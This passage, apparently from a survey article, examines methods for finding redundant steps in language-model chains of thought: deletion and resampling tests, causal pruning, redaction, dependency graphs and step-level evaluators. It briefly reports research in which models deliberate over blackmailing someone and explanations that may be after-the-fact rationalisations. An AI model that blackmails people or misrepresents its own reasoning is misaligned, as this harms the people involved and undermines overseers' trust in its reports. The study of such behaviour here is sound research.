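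Another of their experiments suggests why so few deletions matter. They gave a judge model one part of a chain (the beginning, the middle, the end or a random selection) and asked for the answer. The last twentieth of a QwQ-32B chain was always enough. For DeepSeek-R1, the end of the chain was enough at least 96% of the time, however little of it the judge received. The end of a chain usually states the answer or comes very close, and deleting one earlier step leaves that ending intact. A model can then pass the test by copying the answer, so the low rates are weak evidence that the earlier steps did not help produce it.

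### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Replacing a step and regenerating the rest avoids this problem, because the old ending goes too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a scoring method on this idea, using three quantities adapted from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

- The **probability of sufficiency** belongs to a whole chain. Among cases in which the model answered wrongly with a different chain or none, it is the probability that this chain would have produced the correct answer.
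- The **probability of necessity** belongs to one step. Among cases in which the chain led to the correct answer, it is the probability that the answer becomes wrong when an incorrect step takes the original's place and the model regenerates what follows.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency**, or PNS, is the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and the altered chain does not.

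The difficulty with PNS is that it concerns two outcomes of the same attempt, and an experimenter can observe only one of them. The problem goes away if the original chain always gives the correct answer. Call the original chain S, the altered chain S′ and the correct answer y. Either S′ fails or it also gives y, so

1 = P(S gives y, S′ does not) + P(both give y)

The first term is the PNS. Because S never fails, the second term is simply the probability that S′ gives y. Therefore

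PNS = 1 − P(S′ gives y)

A step's score is thus one minus the success rate after replacement, which an experimenter can estimate by sampling.

The simplification is less safe when the original chain sometimes fails. If S succeeds 90% of the time and S′ succeeds 60% of the time, the PNS could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. Yu and colleagues show that the PNS equals the difference, 0.3, if replacing a step with an incorrect version never turns a wrong answer into a right one. That assumption is doubtful, since two errors can cancel out.

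In practice, the method runs the original chain once and treats it as fully sufficient if the answer is correct. But a model that solves a problem only half the time will still pass this check on half its runs. When it passes and replacing a step leaves the success rate at 50%, the formula gives the step a score of 0.5, even though the replacement made no difference. Scores on hard problems will therefore tend to be too high.

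### The pruning algorithm

The algorithm takes a question, a chain, the correct answer and a threshold, and works as follows:

1. The model answers from the full chain. If the answer is wrong, the algorithm does not prune the chain.
2. Starting with the first step, a rollout model writes an alternative to the current step and continues from there to an answer several times.
3. A validation model scores each continuation. The step's PNS is one minus the average score.
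4. If the PNS is above the threshold, the algorithm keeps the step. Otherwise it drops the step and moves on to the next.

The continuations must differ in meaning from the removed step and from what originally followed it. The validation model also checks whether a continuation is coherent, so the average is not purely a success rate. The printed algorithm makes a single pass, but the text describes repeating the process until every remaining step exceeds the threshold.

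Suppose we test step 4 of the counting problem with ten rollouts and a threshold of 0.5. We keep steps 1 to 3 and replace step 4 with "Add the two counts, which gives 70". Five continuations correct the double counting and reach 60. Two others reach 60 by counting the 40 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 and subtracting that from 100. The remaining three answer 70. Seven of the ten succeed, so the PNS is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm drops the step.

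But the five continuations that corrected the double counting restated step 4. If we discard them under the rule against repetition, two of the remaining five succeed. The PNS is then 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, and the algorithm keeps the step. The label therefore depends on how strictly the experimenter enforces the rule.

Yu and colleagues tried three ways of writing replacement steps. In the direct version, the model continued from the earlier steps. The prompt-based version added an instruction that the next step must differ in meaning from the removed one. In the external version, a reasoning model wrote the original chain and an ordinary model wrote the replacements. The table shows results before and after pruning for the direct version with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and for the external version with chains from DeepSeek-R1. Length is the number of words separated by spaces.

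| Version | Problem set | Steps | Words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Qwen | GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 113.8 → 26.6 | 90.0 → 97.0 |
| Direct, Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 3.7 → 3.0 | 109.2 → 90.4 | 69.7 → 74.5 |
| Direct, Qwen | MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 281.8 → 169.4 | 82.6 → 87.4 |
| Direct, Qwen | AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 531.3 → 522.7 | 16.7 → 23.3 |
| External, DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 451.6 → 135.1 | 99.0 → 99.9 |
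| External, DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 828.8 → 214.5 | 93.2 → 97.6 |
| External, DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 3,052.5 → 1,639.3 | 79.2 → 92.6 |

On GSM8K, pruning removed three quarters of the steps, partly because the problems are easy for the rollout model. A model that can solve a problem unaided will usually recover when any step is replaced, so every step scores low. On AIME, the Qwen chains hardly shrank, probably because most of them led to wrong answers and never reached the pruning stage.

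### How much the gain depends on knowing the answer

Pruning alone cannot explain the rise in accuracy from 90% to 97% on GSM8K if both figures cover all the problems. The algorithm prunes only chains that already led to the correct answer, so it cannot correct the 10% that failed.

The extra seven points most likely come from regeneration. The procedure samples many new continuations and compares them with the known answer, so a continuation that happens to be right could replace a failed chain. For example, a model that is right on 90% of attempts would reach 99% with two independent attempts if someone who knew the answer picked the better one. The 97% was measured on chains built with the answer key, so users should not expect the same gain on new questions.

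Two further experiments are fairer, because the models did not have the answers to the test questions. In one, the pruned chains served as examples in a prompt. Compared with a prompt containing ordinary chains, this prompt shortened DeepSeek-V3's responses on MATH-500 from 599 words to 137 and raised its accuracy from 93.2% to 96.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's responses shrank from 741 words to 366, and its accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.8%. Qwen-2.5-72B's responses became 30% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. The prompt also included instructions to leave out unnecessary steps and to compare each long solution with its pruned version, which may account for some of the effect.

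In the other experiment, Yu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains. They trained separate copies on the unpruned versions, which makes this the best test of pruning itself. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Original | Trained on unpruned chains | Trained on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 77 steps | 81.6%, 55 steps | 78.2%, 33 steps |
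| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6%, 77 steps | 82.8%, 52 steps | 91.7%, 36 steps |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 62 steps | 59.8%, 66 steps | 86.7%, 29 steps |

Training on pruned chains roughly halved the number of steps for all three models without lowering accuracy. On the 2025 AIME problems, it cut the steps by 55% to 85% and left accuracy unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that training on pruned chains shortens reasoning. The evidence that it improves reasoning is mixed, because the first model gained more accuracy from the unpruned chains. People also checked all the training chains for conciseness and quality, so the results may not be due to the algorithm alone.

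### Resampling from a sentence

Regeneration can also show which steps set the direction of a chain. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For every sentence in a chain, the study drew 100 rollouts from the text before that sentence.

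Some rollouts begin with nearly the same sentence as the original, so they reveal little about the original sentence's importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a similarity score to keep only rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning. They compare the distribution of final answers in these rollouts with that in rollouts that include the original sentence. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one is from the other.

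With resampling, sentences that state a plan, express doubt or go back on earlier work scored highest. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an immediate answer before and after each sentence, calculations scored highest. A forced answer changes once the calculation is done, so the calculation gets the high score. But a calculation often follows almost automatically from a plan, so under resampling the plan scores higher, because the model would probably have done the calculation anyway.

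One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward the answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. Over sentences 6 to 12, its chance of finishing with the correct answer, 19, steadily fell. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

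A step the model needs can score low under resampling, because the model may write the same calculation again in nearly every rollout. The score also counts any change in the answers, for better or worse, so a step that makes the answers worse can score high.

Macar and colleagues found that a single resampling can also hide differences between types of sentence. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, all types scored about the same when the replacement sentence only had to differ from the original. Planning sentences stood out only under the stricter procedure, which keeps the removed content from returning.

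### Redacting the evidence a step quotes

Users of commercial models usually cannot edit the chain of thought, but they can edit the question. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), using 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked it again.

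Between 10% and 12% of these redactions changed the answer, depending on the model. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations were often after-the-fact rationalisations. But the experiment removes a clue from the question, and the second run does not use the written step. It therefore tests whether the answer depends on a particular clue, not whether it depends on writing the step.

Medical questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" still leaves the next sentence, which mentions hospital visits for the same infections. A doctor who relied on all of these clues might well give the same diagnosis without one of them.

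Afolabi and colleagues also report that redaction helped more often than it harmed, but their results show that it did more harm than good overall. For ChatGPT-5, redaction corrected initially wrong answers 31% of the time and spoiled initially correct ones 5% of the time. Since the model had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 correctly, redaction gained about 2.5 correct answers and lost about 4.6, which fits the fall in average accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models.

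Some of the corrections may be due to chance. If a model's answer is uncertain, it may change when the question is repeated, so the experiment needs a control that repeats the question without any redaction.

### Searching for a minimal set

Chowdhury and Manocha's greedy search removed 46% of steps on average, but the share varied widely between models and tasks. GPT-5's chains on GSM8K lost 61% of their steps and kept the original answer in 96% of cases. Chains from the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME 2024 lost 34% of their steps and kept the answer in 77% of cases.

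Chowdhury and Manocha compared three ways of choosing which steps to remove. One removes steps at random. Another tests each step once, then removes steps in order, starting with the one whose deletion does the least harm. The greedy search retests the remaining steps after every removal. The table shows how often the answer survived, averaged over four problem sets.

| Share of steps removed | Random | Ranked once | Greedy |
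|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Removing steps by a single ranking does 20 points better than removing them at random, so the individual scores carry useful information. Greedy search gains another seven to nine points. This is roughly the benefit of taking earlier removals into account, since a single ranking may remove both copies of a duplicated step.

The minimal sets were also useful to other models. A model from a different family gave the original answer 88% of the time after reading the full chain, 85% after reading only the minimal set, and 64% after reading a random selection of the same length. This suggests that the sets contain reasoning that other models can follow. Another possible explanation is that many of the sets include a sentence stating the answer.

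The size of a minimal set depends on the definition of a step. The removable share was 51% when Chowdhury and Manocha divided the text into sentences, 46% when they used the models' own numbered steps and 33% when they used paragraphs. A paragraph often contains both a necessary calculation and an unnecessary remark, so both have to stay. The share fell from 46% to between 34% and 39% when the probabilities of the possible answers had to stay nearly the same, rather than just the answer itself.

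### Order of removal

Single-pass methods can give very different results depending on where they start. Suppose each recount in steps 7 to 10 of the counting problem is complete in itself, and we delete one step at a time, keeping the deletion whenever the answer stays 60.

If we start at the beginning, we can delete steps 1 to 9, because step 10 alone gives the answer. If we start at the end, we can delete steps 10 to 7, but we have to keep step 6, because without it the chain would end on the mistaken suggestion in step 5. We then delete step 5, keep steps 4, 3 and 2, which contain the figures for the calculation, and delete step 1. This leaves four steps, but step 6 now corrects a mistake that is no longer there, so a second pass would remove it.

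Both results preserve the answer, but the first is a compact recount and the second is the original derivation, so they would teach a student or another model different things. Reporting only the number of remaining steps leaves out this difference.

### Edited text

Deleting a step can leave incoherent text that the model would never have produced itself, such as a reference to "this value" when the value is gone. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the incoherence rather than the missing content.

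Edits can also have too little effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into chains in which models were considering blackmail. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other chains, and others were sampled from the same model at the same point. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the sampled ones. Only the sampled sentences had large effects on the final decision, sometimes eliminating blackmail.

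These were insertions in a moral dilemma, so the size of the effect may be different for deletions in mathematics. The result still favours replacements that the model itself would plausibly write. Yu and colleagues' replacements only partly meet this standard, because their instructions ask for mathematical expressions without explanation, which is not how a reasoning model normally writes.

### Noise and cost

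Ten rollouts are too few to classify a borderline step reliably. In the worked example, seven successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the true success rate. The PNS could therefore lie anywhere from 0.11 to 0.60, which includes the threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the true success rate after replacement is 60%, so the true PNS is 0.4 and the algorithm should drop the step. With ten rollouts per step, it would mistakenly keep such a step about 17% of the time, or about eight steps in a chain of fifty like it. With 100 rollouts per step, the error rate falls to about 2%.

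Noise may also explain why only 86% of the finished sets in Chowdhury and Manocha's results preserved the answer. The greedy search accepts a removal only if the answer stays the same, so every finished set should preserve it. But a set that passed this check once could fail it on another run.

Running more rollouts quickly increases the compute needed. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence come to about 14,400 per chain. If the average rollout is half as long as the original chain, this takes about 30 million tokens, or some 7,000 times the length of the chain. The number of tokens grows with the square of the chain's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of sentences to test and the length of each rollout. Bogdan and colleagues reduced the total somewhat by ignoring sentences after the answer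 had settled.

Deleting steps while keeping the rest fixed takes much less compute, since each check needs only a short forced answer. A greedy search through 144 sentences could still take up to 10,440 checks, and ten times as many if the experimenter repeats each check ten times to reduce noise. Chowdhury and Manocha's chains averaged only ten steps, and a search through ten steps takes at most 55 checks. For long chains, ranking the steps once is the practical alternative, though it loses the seven to nine points shown above.

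## Measuring repetition and mapping dependencies in the text

Every removal test needs new output from a model, so testing a long chain can take thousands of runs. Another approach uses less compute because it analyzes only the written chain, either looking for steps that repeat earlier ones or mapping which steps the later ones build on. However, it doesn't check whether the model would still reach the same answer without the steps it marks.

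### Shared word sequences

The simplest detectors count the words that two steps have in common. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this while a model is still writing. The model proposes several possible next steps, and the procedure extracts the conclusion of each by splitting the sentence at commas and at words such as "so" and "thus". It then compares the trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) in that conclusion with those in every earlier one. A step's novelty is one minus its highest similarity to any earlier conclusion. Wang and colleagues discard steps with a novelty of 0.5 or less on two sets of logic problems, and 0.4 or less on two sets of exam questions.

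Suppose that, in the count of numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5, one step concludes "there are 50 multiples of 2 up to 100" and a later one concludes "there are 50 multiples of 2 in total". The later conclusion has eight words, which form six trigrams. Four of these also occur in the earlier conclusion: "there are 50", "are 50 multiples", "50 multiples of" and "multiples of 2". If we measure similarity as the fraction of the later conclusion's trigrams that are shared, it is 4/6, or 67%, and the novelty is 0.33. The filter would discard the later step at either threshold.

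Trigram overlap misses paraphrases. "Half of the numbers from 1 to 100 are even" states the same fact as the first conclusion but shares no trigram with it, so it counts as entirely new.

The filter can also discard a necessary step. Suppose step 4 concludes "the total is 60", step 5 wrongly changes this to "the total is 50", and step 6 restores "the total is 60". Both trigrams in step 6 already occur in step 4, so its novelty is zero, but removing it leaves 50 as the chain's last stated total. Step 5 shares only one of its two trigrams with step 4, so its novelty is 0.5 and it passes the 0.4 threshold.

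With this search, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 39.4% on the four sets, compared with 32.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting and 36.7% for a majority vote over six sampled chains. Its final chains were shorter. But the search also favours steps that draw on little-used earlier conclusions, so these figures do not measure the effect of the overlap filter alone.

### Entropy

Entropy measures repetition across a whole text instead of between two steps. A token that makes up a share p of the text contributes −p log p, and the entropy is the sum over all distinct tokens. It is highest when every token is different and falls as tokens recur. *ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, to compare responses of different lengths.

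Measured by normalised entropy, a necessary calculation can appear more redundant than a pointless remark, because routine arithmetic uses a small vocabulary. If each word is a token, the remark "60 is right, yes, 60 is right, yes" has four words that occur twice each, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Eight different words would give 3 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.67. The calculation "5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20" has nine tokens, but four are the number 5 and three are plus signs, so its normalised entropy is only 0.55. The lower score marks the calculation as more redundant, even though it may be the step that produces the answer.

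Cai and colleagues recognise that an intermediate value can be predictable and still be critical for later steps. They therefore give each token an importance score, which combines the log-probability the model assigned to it with the average attention it receives from later tokens (the weight the model gives it when producing them). They leave the most important tokens out of the entropy calculation, which should protect values that later steps use. But word-for-word repetition is very easy to predict, so its tokens have high log-probabilities, and the score may protect some repetition too.

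Cai and colleagues then used the normalised entropy as a reward in training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses became 38% shorter on three English sets of mathematics problems and 54% shorter on three Chinese sets, and its average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on both. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.8%, a difference of one problem. A competing training method, LC-R1, shortened the English responses by 46%. They report that it lowered average accuracy on the English sets by 0.93 points, but their scores for the three sets give an average loss of only 0.09. Entropy therefore seems usable as a training signal for whole responses, but these results do not show that it can identify individual redundant steps.

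### From a chain to a graph

Neither measure takes account of what a step is for. A dependency graph does, by treating each step as a node and drawing edges to show how the steps connect. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, build such graphs automatically, with GPT-5 as the judge model. It labels what each step does, not directly whether the answer needs it. The procedure works as follows:

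1. A program splits the chain at line breaks. GPT-5 merges fragments and divides steps that do more than one thing.
2. GPT-5 labels each step's function, such as inference, verification, correction, repetition or exploration of another approach.
3. GPT-5 finds the steps that state an answer and compares them with the known answer. For programming problems, the program runs the code instead.
4. GPT-5 looks for redundant pairs, in which a later step restates an earlier one or adds only minor detail. The two steps then share one identifier.
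5. The program draws an edge from each step to the next and adds shortcuts. A correction creates a shortcut around the error, and a check that confirms an earlier step creates a shortcut around the check.
6. The program lists all forward routes from the start to each correct answer. Beginning with the shortest, GPT-5 judges whether the answer follows from the steps on that route alone.

The first route to pass is the shortest effective path. The redundancy ratio is the share of all steps that are not on it.

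Here is a seven-step version of the counting problem:

| Step | Text | Function | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2 | Inference | |
| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5 | Inference | |
| 3 | Together that makes 70 | Inference | |
| 4 | No, ten numbers are in both groups, so 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 | Correction of step 3 | From 2 to 4 |
| 5 | Check: 70 less 10 is 60 | Confirmation of step 4 | From 4 to 6 |
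| 6 | So 60 of the numbers qualify | Repetition of step 4 | |
| 7 | The answer is 60 | Conclusion | |

Step 4 already states the correct answer, and the shortcut around step 3 leaves a three-step route through steps 1, 2 and 4. The redundancy ratio is therefore 4/7, or 57%. A truncation test would give 3/7, or 43%, because it counts the mistake in step 3 as needed.

The ordinary edges in this graph follow the order of the text, so the graph can miss a step that is never used. Suppose the model had also worked out, between steps 1 and 2, that there are 33 multiples of 3. No later step uses this figure, but no shortcut skips the step either. Unless GPT-5 labels the step as irrelevant, it stays on the shortest path, because the final check tests only whether the steps on the path are enough. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) avoids this problem with a graph in which an edge from one step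 to another means that the second uses information from the first. In that graph, the multiples of 3 would form a disconnected branch.

### Results for 21 models

Li and colleagues applied their method to 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, general reasoning, programming and science. The table shows averages for eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Steps | Steps on shortest path | Redundancy ratio (%) |
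|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.4 | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5 | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.2 | 1,794 | 45.9 | 10.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 86.8 | 5,823 | 117.4 | 12.3 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.0 | 3,597 | 108.7 | 12.9 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8 | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0 |
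| Qwen3-Max | 85.3 | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5 |

For every model except Qwen3-Max, the shortest path averaged between 7 and 13 steps. The models differ mainly in how much they write beyond that path. DeepSeek-R1's ratio of 78% is close to the 69% to 78% that Zhai and colleagues found by truncation, although the two studies used different questions and defined a step differently.

The low ratio for Gemini 3 Pro may be misleading. The model used nearly 390 tokens per step, compared with about 29 for DeepSeek-R1. Google's interface normally returns a summary of Gemini's thinking, so the graph probably describes the summary while the token count covers the full chain. A summary would leave out much of the repetition. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model whose full chains are available, is a better example of concise reasoning.

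For each domain, Li and colleagues report what the steps did but not how many were redundant. Repetition or clarification made up about 19% of steps in general reasoning, 14% in both mathematics and science, and 8% in programming, where the most common step was working through test cases (28.5%).

To compare difficulty levels, they used the number of edges per step, which is about 1 for a chain that runs straight to its answer and rises with each correction, check or repetition. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 at all five difficulty levels. Open models were mostly between 1.4 and 1.8 and tended to loop more on the easiest and hardest questions than on those in between. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model reached about 2.6 at the second-hardest level.

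To validate the pipeline, Li and colleagues ran it three times on 2,688 chains. Step counts, labels and detected answers were 92% to 96% consistent across runs. GPT-5 also rewrote each shortest path as fluent text with the answer hidden, and the original model, given this text, reached the same answer in 95% of cases. Neither check compares the graphs with human judgement. The pipeline could make the same mistake in all three runs, and the rewriting test shows that the paths are sufficient but not that they are the shortest possible. The test also needs a control in which the model sees only the question.

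### Moving between answers

A graph can also record how a model moves from one answer to another. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) introduces an analyser called TRACE that does this. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides a chain into sub-thoughts that each propose an answer, then labels whether each one verifies or corrects the previous sub-thought, goes back to an earlier one, tries another approach or digresses. Each distinct answer becomes one node. The graph of the ten-step count of multiples would have an edge from 60 to 50, another back to 60, and then four loops at 60 for the recounts.

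Zhang and colleagues found two patterns in chains with at least three intermediate answers. In the Explorer pattern, typical of Qwen3-235B, the correct answer could appear at almost any point, and the model often wasted effort by leaving it to try others. In the Late Landing pattern, typical of Qwen3-32B and two other models, early answers were mostly wrong, and the model reached the right one near the end, then wasted effort verifying it repeatedly.

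Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as reasoning that continues after the gain in accuracy per additional sub-thought falls below a threshold. They could not locate this point from the graph alone, so they used a truncation test. On questions such as which date falls 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B both reached it after eight sub-thoughts. Stopping there instead of completing the full chain raised accuracy from 52.9% to 63.3% for Qwen3-235B and from 83.8% to 84.8% for Qwen3-32B. But they set a different threshold for each model after seeing its accuracy curve.

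They also tried stopping once the model had verified the same answer twice in a row, a rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This roughly halved the length of the chains for both models. Accuracy rose to 62.2% for Qwen3-235B but fell 15 points to 68.9% for Qwen3-32B. Waiting for a third verification brought Qwen3-32B back up to 80.2% and still cut nearly 40% of the text.

### Pruning repeated reflections

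Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, use graphs to remove checks from training data. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "maybe", and a small language model adds the pieces to a graph one at a time. It labels each node as progress, which moves the solution forward, or review, which checks or restates earlier material. Two rules then remove review nodes:

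- A review node goes if fewer than two later nodes build on it, directly or indirectly.
- A review node also goes if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth.

On 3,335 training chains, these rules removed about three quarters of the review nodes and cut the average length from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. Building the graphs cost $20.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the pruned chains, trained them to prefer less redundant solutions, and then used reinforcement learning that penalised length. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 59.7% to 61.0%, while its token count fell from 8,134 to 4,660. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.9% and the token count fell from 7,442 to 4,762.

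The last two stages reward brevity directly, so these results do not isolate the effect of the graph. A comparison that stops after fine-tuning does so better. It uses the 7-billion-parameter model and four versions of the training chains:

| Training chains | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 42.1%, 12,746 tokens | 33.8%, 11,180 tokens |
| Random nodes removed | 40.4%, 9,942 tokens | 31.7%, 9,945 tokens |
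| All review nodes removed | 40.8%, 9,541 tokens | 32.9%, 9,177 tokens |
| Pruned by the two rules | 42.5%, 10,390 tokens | 34.2%, 9,937 tokens |

Pruning by the rules saved 18% of tokens on one set and 11% on the other without lowering accuracy. Its advantage over random pruning is less certain, because the accuracy percentages correspond to counts out of 240, and the rules led by only five or six correct answers on each set. When Yuan and colleagues compared different thresholds for the rules, the same settings scored 43.8% and 36.7%. Two results for one setting therefore differ by up to 2.5 points, as much as the rules and random pruning do. It is fairly clear that a model can learn from chains with most of their checks removed, but it is not clear that the graph is needed to choose which checks to remove.

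People checked 100 nodes from the graphs and agreed with 90% of the review labels and 89% of the progress labels. About 85% of the nodes contained a single reasoning step. They did not check the edges, which the first pruning rule depends on entirely.

### What the text says and what the model used

In all these graphs, a language model mapped which steps depend on which others, as the text presents them. The model that wrote the chain may have relied on something else.

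Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much of each step's dependence on earlier steps their graph captures. The graph links each step to just enough earlier steps to support it. They then compare the token predictions for that step, made by the model that wrote it, in three contexts: with all earlier steps, with only the supporting steps, and with the question alone. The change in predictions when they remove the other steps measures the dependence that the graph misses, and the further change when they also remove the supporting steps measures the dependence that it explains.

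For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the graph missed 18% of the total dependence on the MATH problems, 20% on the harder Omni-MATH-2 and 26% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions. For the final answer alone, it missed only 3% to 5%. When Liu and colleagues gave the model the answer in advance and told it not to mention this, the missed share for the final answer on MATH rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, as it should.

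They also removed the steps with no path to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and problem set. This supports the graphs, but the test is as lenient as single deletion because the steps closest to the answer remain.

The choice of language model for drawing the graph made little difference. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew graphs of the same MATH responses, each pair scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for agreement on edges, where 1 means identical graphs. But models may share the same misreadings, and these responses were easy to map. They came from ordinary instruction-tuned models that set out their work in the required steps, using about 600 tokens per problem. The DeepSeek-R1 chains in Li and colleagues' test were seven times as long and full of false starts.

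Graph structure without the text only weakly indicates which reasoning steps are redundant. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a classifier using graph structure correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The structure contained almost no information about which steps were hallucinated.

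Some of the dependence that Liu and colleagues' graphs miss is visible in the text. The graph keeps only one supporting set for each step, even when several would suffice. In the ten-step count of multiples, the answer could rest on the original derivation or on any of the four recounts. If the graph links the answer to the derivation but the model relied partly on a recount, the measure counts that reliance as missed, even though the recount is in the text.

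## Asking a judge model which steps were needed

A judge model can label a step as needed or unneeded without a removal test or a graph. This takes less work, but there are no known correct labels to check the judge's labels against. Researchers have therefore either inserted steps they know to be useless and counted how many the judge labels as unneeded, or compared the judge's labels with people's.

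### Correct steps that add nothing

Some models already grade reasoning one step at a time. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually for correctness, so that a developer can reward good steps during training. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, tested whether such models also mark down steps that are correct but useless. They built a benchmark called RIV-GSM8K by adding one type of inefficiency to each of 7,473 GSM8K solutions. For a solution containing the line "Adults = 10 * 8 = 80", the five types look like this:

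- **Duplication** repeats the line.
- **Paraphrase** restates it as "10 multiplied by 8 equals 80".
- **Decomposition** replaces it with four smaller steps, which identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result.
- **Circular reasoning** divides 80 by 10 to get 8, then multiplies 8 by 10 to get 80 again.
- **Irrelevance** adds a true remark, such as that the adults spent their money on tickets and not on snacks.

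A program made the duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the other four types, with instructions to keep the text true and not to advance the solution. Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each of those four types by hand. All the circular examples and 29 of the irrelevant ones met the requirements, but four of the 30 decompositions did not, mainly because a simple equation is hard to split further.

The table shows the percentage of steps each evaluator kept. In each cell, the first number is for inserted steps and the second is for the original steps of the same solutions.

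| Evaluator | Duplication | Paraphrase | Decomposition | Circular | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84 / 95 | 89 / 95 | 91 / 95 | 87 / 96 | 90 / 95 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 82 / 87 | 91 / 93 | 85 / 92 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 66 / 99 | 73 / 99 | 79 / 99 | 48 / 97 | 15 / 96 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78 / 96 | 73 / 95 | 76 / 96 | 38 / 93 | 3 / 91 |
| CAID | 0 / 58 | 2 / 56 | 20 / 51 | 2 / 48 | 16 / 52 |

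The first two evaluators kept more than 80% of the inserted steps of every type. Their training makes this unsurprising, since a true statement is still true when repeated. ReasonEval also has a redundancy score, learned from human labels. It removed most of the irrelevant steps but kept about three quarters of the paraphrases.

### Scoring information density

CAID, short for context-aware information density, is Lee and Yu's own method. It isn't a judge model in the usual sense. It combines four measurements from two small models, one that turns text into vectors and one (GPT-2) that predicts the next token:

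- **Similarity** compares a step with the one before it. If the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.85, CAID deletes the step.
- **Relevance** compares the step with the question. Below 0.25, CAID deletes the step.
- **Density** is the logarithm of the step's perplexity divided by its length. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text. Below 0.1, CAID marks the step for merging with its neighbour.
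- **Semantic delta** is how far the vector for the whole text so far moves when the step is added. CAID marks the step for merging if the movement is below a threshold that starts at about 0.03 and shrinks by 5% with each step.

The density formula strongly favours short steps. The logarithm of perplexity is already an average per token, so the formula divides by length twice. A 15-token step with an average of 2 scores 0.13 and passes, while a 25-token step with the same average scores 0.08 and CAID flags it, even though the longer step contains more information in total.

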